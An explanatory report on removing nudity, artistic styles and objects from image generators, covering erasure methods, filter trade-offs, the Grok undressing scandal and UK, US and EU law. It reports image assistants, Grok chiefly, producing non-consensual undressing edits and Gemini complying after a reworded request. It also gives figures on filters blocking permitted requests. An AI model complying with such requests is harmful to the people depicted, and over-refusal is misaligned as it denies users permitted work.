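# Removing nudity, artistic styles and objects from text-to-image services: what it means and how to test it

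## How does a text-to-image service work, and where can unwanted content be stopped?

A text-to-image service makes or edits pictures from written requests. The user types a sentence, sometimes adds a photograph, and receives a picture, often in under a minute. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The core of a service is an image model, a neural network that has learned from many captioned pictures how words relate to images. Companies usually add programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out, and "service" here means the model and these checks together.

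Image models also learn to produce content that their developers don't want. Developers train them on huge collections of pictures from the web, often with little curation, and Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that these include sexual images and copyrighted material. Removal means any measure that keeps a concept out of what users receive. A concept can be a kind of content (nudity), an artist's style (Van Gogh) or a class of object (church). What a removal measure can act on depends on how the service works, which is easiest to understand by following one harmless request, "a church in the style of Van Gogh", through it.

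### From a sentence to a picture

Most research on removal concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Researchers usually test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose parameters anyone can download.

The request goes first to a text encoder, a network that turns text into numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions to give a caption and a matching picture similar numbers. The encoder splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Words with related meanings, such as "church", "cathedral" and "chapel", get similar embeddings. The image model receives only the embeddings, so a list of banned words does not change what it can draw, and other wordings can produce nearly the same embeddings.

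The program then generates a block of random noise. In Stable Diffusion, this block is a latent, a compressed form of a picture that takes much less computation to process than the pixels themselves.

The network learns to recognize noise by training on real pictures with captions. Developers compress a picture, mix in a known amount of noise, and have the network predict that noise from the mixture and the caption. They then adjust the network to shrink the squared difference between its prediction and the noise they added. After enough examples, the network can estimate which part of almost any mixture is noise. To generate the Van Gogh church, the program gives the network pure noise and the embeddings for the prompt, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats the process with the slightly cleaner result. Cai and colleagues use 30 such steps, and other experiments use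 50. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

The words enter at every step through cross-attention, a type of layer inside the network. For each region of the unfinished picture, cross-attention calculates how much weight to give each token and mixes in information from the tokens in those proportions. Where a steeple is forming, "church" may get a large weight. "Van Gogh" can get a large weight almost everywhere, because brushwork and colour affect the whole picture. Since the text influences the picture through these layers, several methods for removing a concept edit only them.

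### Guidance

A network that merely takes the request into account tends to follow it loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition (the class label or caption) at random for some of the examples, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without one. At generation time the program asks for both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

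e_guided = e(x) + w[e(x,c) − e(x)]

Here x is the current noisy picture and c is the embedded request. The network predicts noise e(x) without the request and e(x,c) with it. The bracketed term is the difference that the request makes, and the guidance scale, w, sets how far to push in that direction.

A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 and 0.50 at two points of the latent without the request, and 0.30 and 0.46 with the request "a church in the style of Van Gogh". The request changes the predictions by +0.10 and −0.04. Cai and colleagues normally use a scale of w = 7.5, which multiplies these differences to +0.75 and −0.30. Adding them to the predictions without the request gives guided predictions of 0.95 and 0.20. Each is well outside the range of the network's two predictions for that point, because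 guidance is meant to exaggerate the effect of the request. The formula gives the plain prediction with the request when w = 1, and the prediction without it when w = 0. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w)e(x,c) − w·e(x), so their w is one lower, and 6.5 gives the same result.) Stronger guidance produces clearer pictures with less variety among them.

The formula matters for removal because a negative w steers the prediction away from the prompt. If c is "Van Gogh" alone and w is −1, the same four numbers give 0.10 and 0.54, a prediction that leads away from Van Gogh. Some methods subtract a term of this kind while the picture is forming. Others use the reversed prediction as a training target, so that the network itself learns to steer away from Van Gogh when a prompt contains the name.

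### Models that produce a picture token by token

Some leading services have moved to a different design. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model, but in March 2025 the company's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described ChatGPT's image generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". xAI had already announced Aurora, an autoregressive image model for its chatbot Grok, in *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), though it has since released a newer image model.

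An autoregressive model makes a picture in the way a language model writes a sentence. A separate network first learns a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens, each standing for a small piece of image. The main model then predicts the first token from the request, the second from the request and the first token, and so on, often for thousands of tokens. The probability of a whole picture is the product of all these single predictions:

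p(picture | request) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The Van Gogh church would typically appear row by row, starting with the sky, with each new piece depending on those already in place. A variant predicts the whole picture at low resolution, then at progressively higher resolutions.

Most erasure research uses open diffusion models, and there are good reasons to doubt that its results carry over to models that generate a picture token by token. A diffusion model reworks the entire picture at every step, while a token-by-token model has only a partial picture until the end, and the order of its tokens encodes where things are. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known diffusion method directly to Liquid, an open token-by-token model, to erase Coca-Cola branding. The method compares a prediction made with the concept's name to one made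 without it. In a diffusion model, both predictions start from the same noisy picture, but in the adapted version each followed its own partial picture, so the comparison mixed the effect of the name with accidental differences between two unrelated images. Training on that signal ruined Liquid's pictures well before the branding disappeared.

Shakibania and colleagues got much better results once they gave both predictions the same partial picture and trained on whole sequences of tokens. So erasure in these models is possible, but it seems to need its own methods. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) reports that methods designed for diffusion also "do not transfer well" to the low-to-high-resolution variant. Both research teams were proposing replacements for the methods they criticised, so they had some interest in showing those methods fail. Still, the mismatch follows from how the two kinds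 of model work, and few researchers have tested the alternatives. *EAR* (2025), an early attempt at erasure in a token-by-token model, described such methods as still relatively scarce in mid-2025.

Outsiders also may not know what kind of model a hosted service uses. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram in which a token model's output goes to a diffusion stage. This suggests a mixture of the two designs, but the diagram may not describe the actual system. When OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, it declined to say whether the model was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Even a sound erasure result for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore predict little about the image generator that most people use.

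### Where content can be stopped

Unwanted content can be stopped at six points between the web pictures a model learns from and the image on a user's screen. Who can stop it depends on how the public gets access to the model. In a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's computers, and users only send requests and receive pictures. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can run the model on their own machine, alter it, and leave out the provider's filters.

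| Place | What can happen there | Who controls it in a hosted service | Who controls it in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out pictures that show the concept | The model's developer | The developer, before release |
| Model weights | Edit or retrain the network | The provider | The developer before release, then anyone with a copy |
| Sampling process | Steer the steps that form the picture | The provider | Whoever runs the model |
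| Request | Refuse or block the text | The provider | Whoever runs the model |
| Uploaded picture | Refuse to edit certain images | The provider | Whoever runs the model |
| Finished picture | Inspect the result and withhold it | The provider | Whoever runs the model |

A company that offers somebody else's open-weight model on its own website provides its visitors with a hosted service. It controls everything in the table except the training data.

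OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes in some detail a hosted service with measures at four of the six places. OpenAI runs classifiers over the training data to reduce harmful material. A language model checks each request against company policy before it reaches the image model. A second system, which interprets both text and images, then examines the request together with any uploaded picture. The same system checks the finished image before the user sees it. Uploads need their own check because a harmless request and a harmless picture can be harmful together. For example, "change her clothes" is harmless with a drawing of a doll but may not be with a photograph of a classmate.

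The church would probably pass all of these checks. Even the rule OpenAI described in 2025, to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, would not apply to Van Gogh, who died in 1890. A provider that wanted to block his style could quickly add his name to that rule without changing the model. It could also alter the model so that his name no longer produces swirling skies. Users who type the name would notice little difference between the two measures at first. But if someone ran the model outside the service, only the second would still work, because it is part of the model's weights.

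The rule about names is a filter, a check outside the image model that blocks a request, an uploaded picture or a finished picture. The alteration is concept erasure, which means changing the image model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a concept. Some papers call this concept unlearning. Cai and colleagues count both steering during sampling and changes to the weights as erasure, while Shakibania and colleagues reserve the word for permanent changes to the weights, arguing that these are much harder to get around. The distinction matters less in a hosted service, because users can reach neither the weights nor the sampling program. It matters a great deal for an open-weight model, because the person running it can delete the code that does the steering. The publisher of such a model can make lasting promises only about the training data and the weights, and others can still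 alter the weights later.

### Two measures, and why one is not enough

The success of a removal is judged by erasure strength and utility. Erasure strength is how rarely the concept appears after removal, over a stated set of requests. Utility is how well the service still produces everything that was not meant to be removed. *EAR* calls these erasure completeness and utility preservation, and treats them as objectives that every method has to meet at once.

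A strength score can mislead if it is reported without a utility score. Suppose a provider removes Van Gogh's style by replacing its model with a program that returns a blank grey square. A tester sends a hundred requests for Van Gogh pictures and finds his style in none of the results, so the service gets a perfect score for strength. The tester then requests a hundred other things, such as a plain photograph of a church, and gets a hundred grey squares, so the utility score is zero. A report that gave only the strength score would make this useless service look like the best on the market.

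The same problem occurs in a milder form with real methods, which can remove the target but also leave the model worse at drawing other things. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, for ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, and used automatic classifiers to check what the altered models drew. When asked for the target by name, models altered with STEREO produced a recognisable target in 0.0% of pictures, compared with 4.4% for UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers by a direct calculation. For requests unrelated to the erased concept, however, the classifiers recognised the right subject in only 52.8% of the STEREO pictures, compared with 75.0% of the UCE pictures. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to become worse at the target, left the target in 0.6% of pictures and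 scored 52.2% on unrelated requests.

Filters that refuse more requests can also make a service safer while blocking more permitted requests. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI compared its system with and without refusals by the chat model, which receives requests before the image generator does. On conversations in which hired testers had tried to break the rules, the refusals raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts modelled on ordinary use, safe outcomes rose only from 92.9% to 93.2%, and permitted requests that went through fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. How many permitted requests a removal measure blocks, like how well it works, depends heavily on which requests the tester sends.

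## What counts as unsafe content, an artistic style or an object class?

A score for erasure strength also depends on which pictures the tester counts as containing the concept, and researchers have no agreed rule for this. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that the word "concept" has no standard definition. They sort targets roughly into five groups: objects, celebrities, artist styles, intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and content that is "not safe for work".

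The definition of the removed concept affects measurements of both erasure strength and utility. Suppose a provider says it has removed nudity, and its service then draws Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*. The picture counts against erasure strength if the provider's definition includes classical art. If the definition excludes classical art, the service was right to draw the picture, and refusing would have counted against utility. A provider that never states its definition can choose whichever one makes its results look better.

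### Unsafe content

Nudity concerns what is visible in a picture, while sexual content concerns what the picture depicts. An anatomical drawing can show nudity without being sexual, and a scene between two clothed people can still be sexual. Providers' published rules often depend instead on whether the people in the picture agreed to it and whether they are adults.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" and any sexualisation of people under 18. They don't mention nudity and have no rule on medical images, classical art or swimwear. Google's policy for its Gemini assistant, quoted in SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), also bans content that "facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery". In March 2025 OpenAI stated a broader aim for ChatGPT's image generator, to prevent "erotic or sexually exploitative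 imagery", with no condition about consent. On a plain reading, all three rules allow a diagram of a breast examination and Botticelli's Venus. A company that enforced them perfectly could claim to block fake nudes of real people, but not to have removed nudity.

Whether a swimwear picture counts as unsafe depends largely on how it was made. In early January 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a photograph and have Grok put the person in a bikini. On 14 January, according to SmarterArticles, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". That rule doesn't cover a request for an invented woman on a beach, even if the finished picture looks much the same, so a filter that only measures bare skin can't apply it.

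Rules about children are much stricter. When it launched the 2025 image generator, OpenAI refused every edit of an uploaded photorealistic picture of a child, however innocent. It enforced this with a classifier tuned to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on almost 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. A fifth of the pictures it labelled as photorealistic children were something else. OpenAI accepted that some young-looking adults would be unable to use the editor as a result. It also limited what users could create if it believed they were under 18. A filter can apply such a limit to some users only, whereas a change to the model's weights affects everyone.

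For violence and hate, providers look at context. In 2025, OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings, but tried to prevent photorealistic gore "in certain contexts". Users could generate hateful symbols for critical, educational or neutral purposes, as long as the picture didn't clearly endorse extremism. A swastika has the same shape in a history lesson and on a recruitment poster, so erasing it from the model would prevent both uses. Complete success under OpenAI's rule would mean blocking every recruitment poster while still allowing all the educational images.

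The list of unsafe categories also varies. *EMMA* (2026), a benchmark for concept erasure, uses seven, including "shocking" and "illegal activity". OpenAI used nine in its September 2026 tests, including political content and a miscellaneous group that covers religious satire and compromising depictions of real people. *EMMA* also asked four English speakers to identify concepts, from five options each time, using one-sentence descriptions that didn't name them. They chose the right unsafe category 79% of the time, compared with 100% for everyday objects. The test was small, but it suggests that categories such as "harassment" and "hate" overlap even for people.

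In a provider's own figures, unsafe content is whatever the provider's chosen judge counts as unsafe. In OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a picture counted as violating if an automated grader applying the company's policy judged it so by consensus over ten judgements. OpenAI had also moved away from matching pictures against a list of categories and towards judging the risk of real harm. That is a reasonable way to run a service, but it makes the figures hard to compare over time. If OpenAI relaxed its policy, its violation rate would fall even if the pictures stayed the same.

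### A hijab and a dress

On 1 October 2026 the Guardian published a small experiment that shows how much the definition of unsafe content is a matter of choice. Its reporter, Johana Bhuiyan, asked four AI assistants to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied, and that Gemini did so when asked to make the woman look more "western". Anthropic's Claude doesn't edit pictures. But ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports the same difference, though it says that the assistants refused only some of the dress requests.

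SmarterArticles reports that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. ChatGPT's stated reason for treating the garments differently was that without the dress the woman's body would be exposed, whereas the hijab edit altered only what she wore on her head. Grok's reply called the hijab edit "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". After refusing to remove the dress, Grok offered a "less explicit version" that might show the woman in underwear.

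Refusing the dress and removing the hijab are consistent if the aim is to prevent sexual exposure, but not if it is to prevent undressing someone against her will, because many women who wear a hijab believe their hair should stay covered. ChatGPT expressed this second view later in the conversation, when it described exposed hair as a possible "violation of privacy or religious practice". Measuring the picture cannot settle which definition of harm is right. In March 2025 OpenAI's then head of model behaviour wrote, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing real-world harm. Under that approach, someone at the company has to decide what counts as harm, and to whom.

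Gemini, by contrast, stated a rule that covered both the hijab and the dress but failed to enforce it. It first refused to remove clothing or head coverings from people's pictures without their consent, then produced the picture when the request was reworded.

The test was limited to a handful of requests, and the woman in the picture was AI-generated, so no real person's consent was at stake. Because a chatbot's explanation for a refusal is itself generated text, it may not describe the rule that caused the refusal. The companies declined to comment.

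But users have made the same kind of edit to images of real people. WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from early January 2026, and SmarterArticles reports that in about 5% of them, users had removed religious or cultural clothing from a woman or added it. In September a French politician, Julien Odoul, posted an AI-altered photograph of a stranger that showed her with uncovered hair, a sleeveless top and trousers instead of her hijab and long dress. X's January rule about revealing clothing did not mention head coverings.

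A provider's policy can also forbid an edit that its service still performs. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, told users not to edit pictures of real people without their explicit consent. That rule forbids uncovering a stranger's hair as well as removing her dress. But it is an instruction to users, and a service can't easily check whether the person in a photograph agreed. Only a test of the service can show what it has removed, because a policy just describes what the provider wants.

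### Artistic styles

A style is even harder to define. Van Gogh's includes thick paint, swirling lines and strong colour contrasts, but other painters used all of these too. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove related styles, such as that of Edvard Munch, who painted *The Scream*. They also raise the harder possibility that erasing Van Gogh should affect Munch but not the other way round, presumably because Munch, the younger painter, may owe part of his style to Van Gogh, who owes nothing to him.

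Whether removing one painter's style should also affect similar styles depends on why the provider wants it gone. If the aim is to stop people from imitating that painter, any damage to Munch's style is a loss of utility. If the aim is to keep a certain look out of the results, a swirling Munch sky means the removal was incomplete. Lu and colleagues leave the question open and add that current methods can't offer this level of control. They found that methods which suppress a concept more deeply tend to do more damage to related ones, so a provider's choice of method may determine how much similar styles are affected.

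*EMMA* lists Van Gogh and Munch as separate targets among its 40 styles, which in effect treats Munch as a bystander. Its human test suggests that the separation is not always clear. People matched a description of a picture to the right artist 80% of the time, against 93% for celebrities. The test included only ten artists, and two of the four wrong options in each question were deliberately similar.

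A provider also has to say what users will get instead of the removed content. For one erasure method, *EMMA* mapped "Van Gogh" to the general phrase "art style". If a user requests "a church in the style of Van Gogh", a sensible result would be a painting of a church in no particular artist's style. Moon and colleagues call this selective alignment, meaning that the model leaves out the removed concept but still draws everything else in the request.

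### The name and the look

Providers have mostly dealt with artists' names, which are much easier to define than styles. In March 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its new image generator could imitate some artists when a prompt named them. It responded with the rule against requests for a living artist's style, but did not claim to have removed the styles from the model. It described the rule as a conservative measure while it learned how artists used the tool.

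The limits of the rule showed within days, when people used ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025), OpenAI said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist, co-founded the studio and directed many of its best-known films. Under the rule, a user could not ask for Miyazaki's style but could ask for Ghibli's, even though the two requests might well produce the same picture.

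The service did not apply even this distinction consistently. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some Ghibli requests went through and others triggered copyright warnings. The Decoder suggested the warnings might come from the language model's own behavior rather than a deliberate restriction. This is another reason to be careful about inferring a company's policy from a chatbot's replies.

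Adobe has a stricter rule about names for people who submit AI-generated pictures to its stock library. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars them from using artists' names, or phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by", in prompts, titles or keywords. Adobe's examples include Yayoi Kusama, the Japanese artist famous for her polka dots. A contributor who asks for a yellow pumpkin covered in rows of black dots uses none of the barred words but may still get a picture very like her work.

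OpenAI's current position on living artists' styles is unclear from its recent documents. The November 2026 usage policies ban attempts to infringe intellectual property rights but don't mention artistic styles, and the September 2026 system card has no test category for them. The 2025 refusal may still be in place, but neither document gives figures on how well it works.

A provider that claims to have removed a style could therefore mean either the artist's name or the look. Removing the name completely means that no request containing it, in any spelling or language, produces a picture in that style. Removing the look completely means that no request at all does so, even one that describes the brushwork in detail, and the provider has to say who decides that a picture looks like a Van Gogh. There is little research on the artists whom OpenAI's rule was meant to protect. All 40 of *EMMA*'s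 artists are dead, as are the three in Lu and colleagues' experiments (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). A living illustrator with a few hundred pictures online may be easier or harder to erase than Van Gogh.

### Object classes

Researchers test erasure on some objects that few companies would have any reason to remove. The ten that Lu and colleagues used include a church, a parachute, a cassette player, a French horn and a tench, which is a freshwater fish. These objects are useful for testing because they are clearly defined and easy to detect. All ten are categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so an existing classifier can check thousands of pictures for each object.

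A provider that removes churches has to decide whether cathedrals, chapels and a distant steeple in a landscape count as churches. It also has to choose a replacement. Following the settings of two existing methods, *EMMA* replaced "cat" with "animal" for one and with "sky" for the other. Both could remove every cat, but a user who asked for a cat on a sofa would probably rather have a dog there than a patch of sky. Removal would be completely successful if no request produced the object, related things such as other fish or other buildings came out as before, and the rest of the scene stayed as the user described it.

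Moon and colleagues left ordinary objects out of their benchmark. They argued that a target such as "car" is often too general and that removing it would be unrealistic in many cases. Cars appear in many kinds of street scenes, and a model without them would be much less useful. Five of the six erasure methods in their survey had been tried on objects, so leaving objects out departed from common practice. Moon and colleagues instead chose 33 targets that somebody might want to remove: ten celebrities, ten artist styles, ten pieces of intellectual property and three kinds of unsafe content.

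Objects are still useful for practice, because a method that can't remove a tench is unlikely to manage nudity. But success with a tench is much weaker evidence that a method can remove nudity, which can appear in almost any scene even when the request doesn't mention it. Moon and colleagues ran into this difference when they tested whether models could leave out a target and keep the rest of the scene. They skipped unsafe content because it tends to affect the meaning of the whole prompt. Lu and colleagues also left abstract concepts such as violence out of their study.

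Providers do care about some targets that resemble objects, such as characters and logos. Their fixed designs make them fairly easy to recognise, but removing one can also remove related things or things with the same name. Moon and colleagues warn that removing Mickey Mouse might also remove Minnie Mouse. *EMMA* lists the Apple logo as a brand and the apple as an object, so a method that targets only the word "apple" could remove the fruit along with the logo.

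OpenAI's rules on weapons concern what an image would help someone do, rather than which objects it shows. In 2025 the company aimed to block images that give advice or instructions on weapons, which would still allow a picture of a knight carrying a sword. A forbidden image might be a diagram made mostly of text and arrows, and erasing an object from the model would not prevent it. In April 2026 a bioweapons expert examined infographics from ChatGPT Images 2.0 for OpenAI and judged a few of them accurate enough to potentially help a novice make dangerous substances.

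What counts as unsafe has changed for pictures of real people. OpenAI tried to stop its earlier DALL·E models from producing any picture of a public figure. In March 2025 it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, who can opt out, but it kept a ban on photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Its current policies forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which seems to allow an obvious caricature. Complete success now means that the service produces no deceptive pictures of a politician, rather than no pictures of the politician's face at all.

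Private individuals need a different kind of protection, because an image model has probably never learned a particular schoolchild's name or face, and there may be nothing to erase. The face comes from a photograph that a classmate uploads, so the provider has to stop the edit at that point.

### Who is harmed on each side of the line

Failed removal and excessive removal usually hurt different people, which is why providers can't settle these boundaries by always choosing the stricter option.

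| Category | Boundary the provider has to state | Who is harmed if removal fails | Who loses if it goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content | What may be visible, consent, age, and whether an edit of a real person counts differently | People in fake intimate pictures, especially children | Medical illustrators, art teachers, young-looking adults |
| Violence and hate | Realism, context, and whether the picture endorses what it shows | Targets of threats and propaganda | Historians, teachers, game and film artists |
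| Artistic style | The artist's name or the look, and which related styles may change | Artists who compete with imitations of their own work | Users who want a related style, such as Munch's |
| Ordinary objects | Which varieties and partial views count | Usually nobody | Anyone whose scene would normally include the object |
| Characters and logos | The exact design or anything that resembles it | Owners of the design, buyers of fake goods | Parodists, and users who want Minnie Mouse or an apple |
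| Weapons | The object itself or instructions for making it | Potential victims of an attack | Illustrators, museums, game designers |
| Real people's faces | Identity, realism and consent | The person in the picture, and people whom it deceives | Satirists, biographers, people who resemble a celebrity |

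## Why do providers remove this content, and what does the law require?

A provider's reasons for removing content largely determine how it defines that content. A company that only wants to obey the law can allow all legal content, but one that also sells to schools or depends on Apple's app store has to remove more.

### What providers hope to gain

Providers' most pressing aim is to avoid producing pictures that are illegal in themselves, above all sexual images of children. English law treats indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, which include realistic generated pictures, much like real photographs.

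Providers also want to protect people whose pictures others use without consent, though much of that harm is beyond their control. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Many of those links were old search entries, or pages that advertised undressing tools beside a politician's portrait. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. They say most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore.

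Providers also face pressure from other companies. Apple and Google control which apps reach most phones, and in January 2026 three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok from their stores. On 2 December the European Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they stop apps that make non-consensual sexual images from spreading on their platforms, as Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*. Business customers worry more about copyright. An advertiser that publishes a generated picture in which Mickey Mouse appears unintentionally may itself face a copyright claim from Disney.

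A service for minors needs tighter limits than a service for adults. Grok has a "spicy" mode, which attracts adults who want sexual content. A provider with such a mode can't remove all nudity, so it has to tell invented people from real ones and adults from children, which is much harder than telling naked people from clothed ones.

Rights-holders' demands can also change. Disney sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of Disney characters, then agreed in December to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI. A provider can lift a filter when a licence begins and restore it when the licence ends. If the provider had erased Mickey Mouse from the model's weights, it would have to train the model to draw him again.

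### The Grok case

In late December 2025, X, which like xAI belongs to Elon Musk, made it much easier to edit posted photographs with Grok, and the bikini edits multiplied. Within days, users were asking Grok in public replies to undress strangers, sometimes down to transparent underwear. They did the same to children, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that they also had Grok put children in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt.

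The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok's account posted about 3 million sexualised pictures in eleven days, and that some 23,000 of those appeared to show children. It based this on a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures the account posted. The New York Times's estimate was lower, at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days. Vergnolle presents the 23,000 as a minimum count of child sexual abuse material, but the estimate doesn't support that, because it extrapolates from a sample and the group counted swimwear and other revealing clothing as sexualised, which many criminal laws don't cover. Even if only a tenth of the 23,000 were illegal, though, Grok would have produced about 200 illegal pictures a day.

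On 9 January xAI limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make the same pictures on X, though their payment details were on file, and non-subscribers could still edit photographs in the separate Grok app. X's rule of 14 January against putting real people in revealing clothing went further because it also applied to subscribers. X also promised to block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear if the user was in a country where such pictures are illegal.

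Reuters then tested the restrictions using fully clothed photographs of its own reporters. Grok's public account had largely stopped producing sexualised pictures, but the chatbot had not. It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, often after a reporter had told it that the person in the photograph did not consent. About a hundred requests from nine reporters are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they show that restricting one way of using a service may leave another unrestricted, and that a company's announcement applies only to the one it names.

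Understaffing may explain some of this. Vergnolle, citing internal documents reported by the Washington Post, writes that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to decide. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The investigation was still open in mid-October, when Ofcom (2026) published an update.

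The European Commission also opened proceedings in January under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X has filed so far mentions Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote, on 3 December 2026. Its decision will matter to other companies that attach an image generator to a social network, because a narrow reading of the law would let them leave the generator out of their risk assessments.

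Authorities elsewhere acted under other laws. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. In February, Paris prosecutors searched X's offices and Ireland's data protection regulator began an inquiry into the handling of personal data.

### Who has to do what about intimate and abusive images

The laws that matter here apply at three stages: when someone publishes a picture, when someone makes one, and when someone supplies the tool.

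The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, whether the picture is a photograph or a computer-made forgery. The offence is subject to conditions on matters such as harm and public concern. Since 19 May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have also needed a complaints procedure. Once the person in a picture sends a valid request, the platform must take the picture down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Act does not require a provider to stop its model from making such pictures, and a service that returns pictures privately, with nowhere to post them, may fall outside the removal duty.

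The UK now has a 48-hour limit too, as Shultz and colleagues note, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the UK duty, as worded in April, as one to run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take down reported images. Under that wording, missing a single image would not automatically be a breach, because the duty concerns how the platform works.

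UK law also applies to the person who makes the picture. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, according to Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*. Parliament had approved the offence in summer 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the Grok scandal, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. The picture must look like a photograph or film and show the person in an "intimate state", which can include wearing only underwear. The offence is aimed at users and does not require the service to adopt any particular safeguard.

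#### British rules on tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends liability to those who make the tools. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. A program or online service counts if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for that purpose. The ministers responsible said in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the offence would cover apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not the people in the pictures consent.

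A person charged with this offence has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. An app called Undress Anyone would clearly meet the definition of a generator. A general image service probably would not, but a court might decide otherwise if its owner promoted an undressing feature or ignored what most people used the service for. The defence could then decide the case, and the provider would have to produce evidence of its efforts.

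The rule on child abuse is stricter, with no defence of reasonable steps. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. People who possess or supply such a tool can plead that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, but its maker can't. The section had not come into force by late July 2026. It seems to be aimed at models specially trained to create these images, since an ordinary image model is not "made or adapted" for abuse merely because someone could misuse it. The Act also lets ministers permit approved organisations to possess such tools for testing.

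Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a service whose AI tool can generate pornography must use effective age checks to keep children away from it. The provider may still generate otherwise legal pornography for adults.

#### The EU ban

The most detailed rule on image generators is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds two practices to those the EU's AI Act prohibits. One concerns AI systems that make realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other concerns systems that make child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers agreed on the ban after the outrage over Grok, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

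A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations. In the first, the system is intended to make such material. In the second, the provider has no such intention, but both of these conditions hold:

- users can foreseeably and repeatably obtain the material without significant technical modification
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

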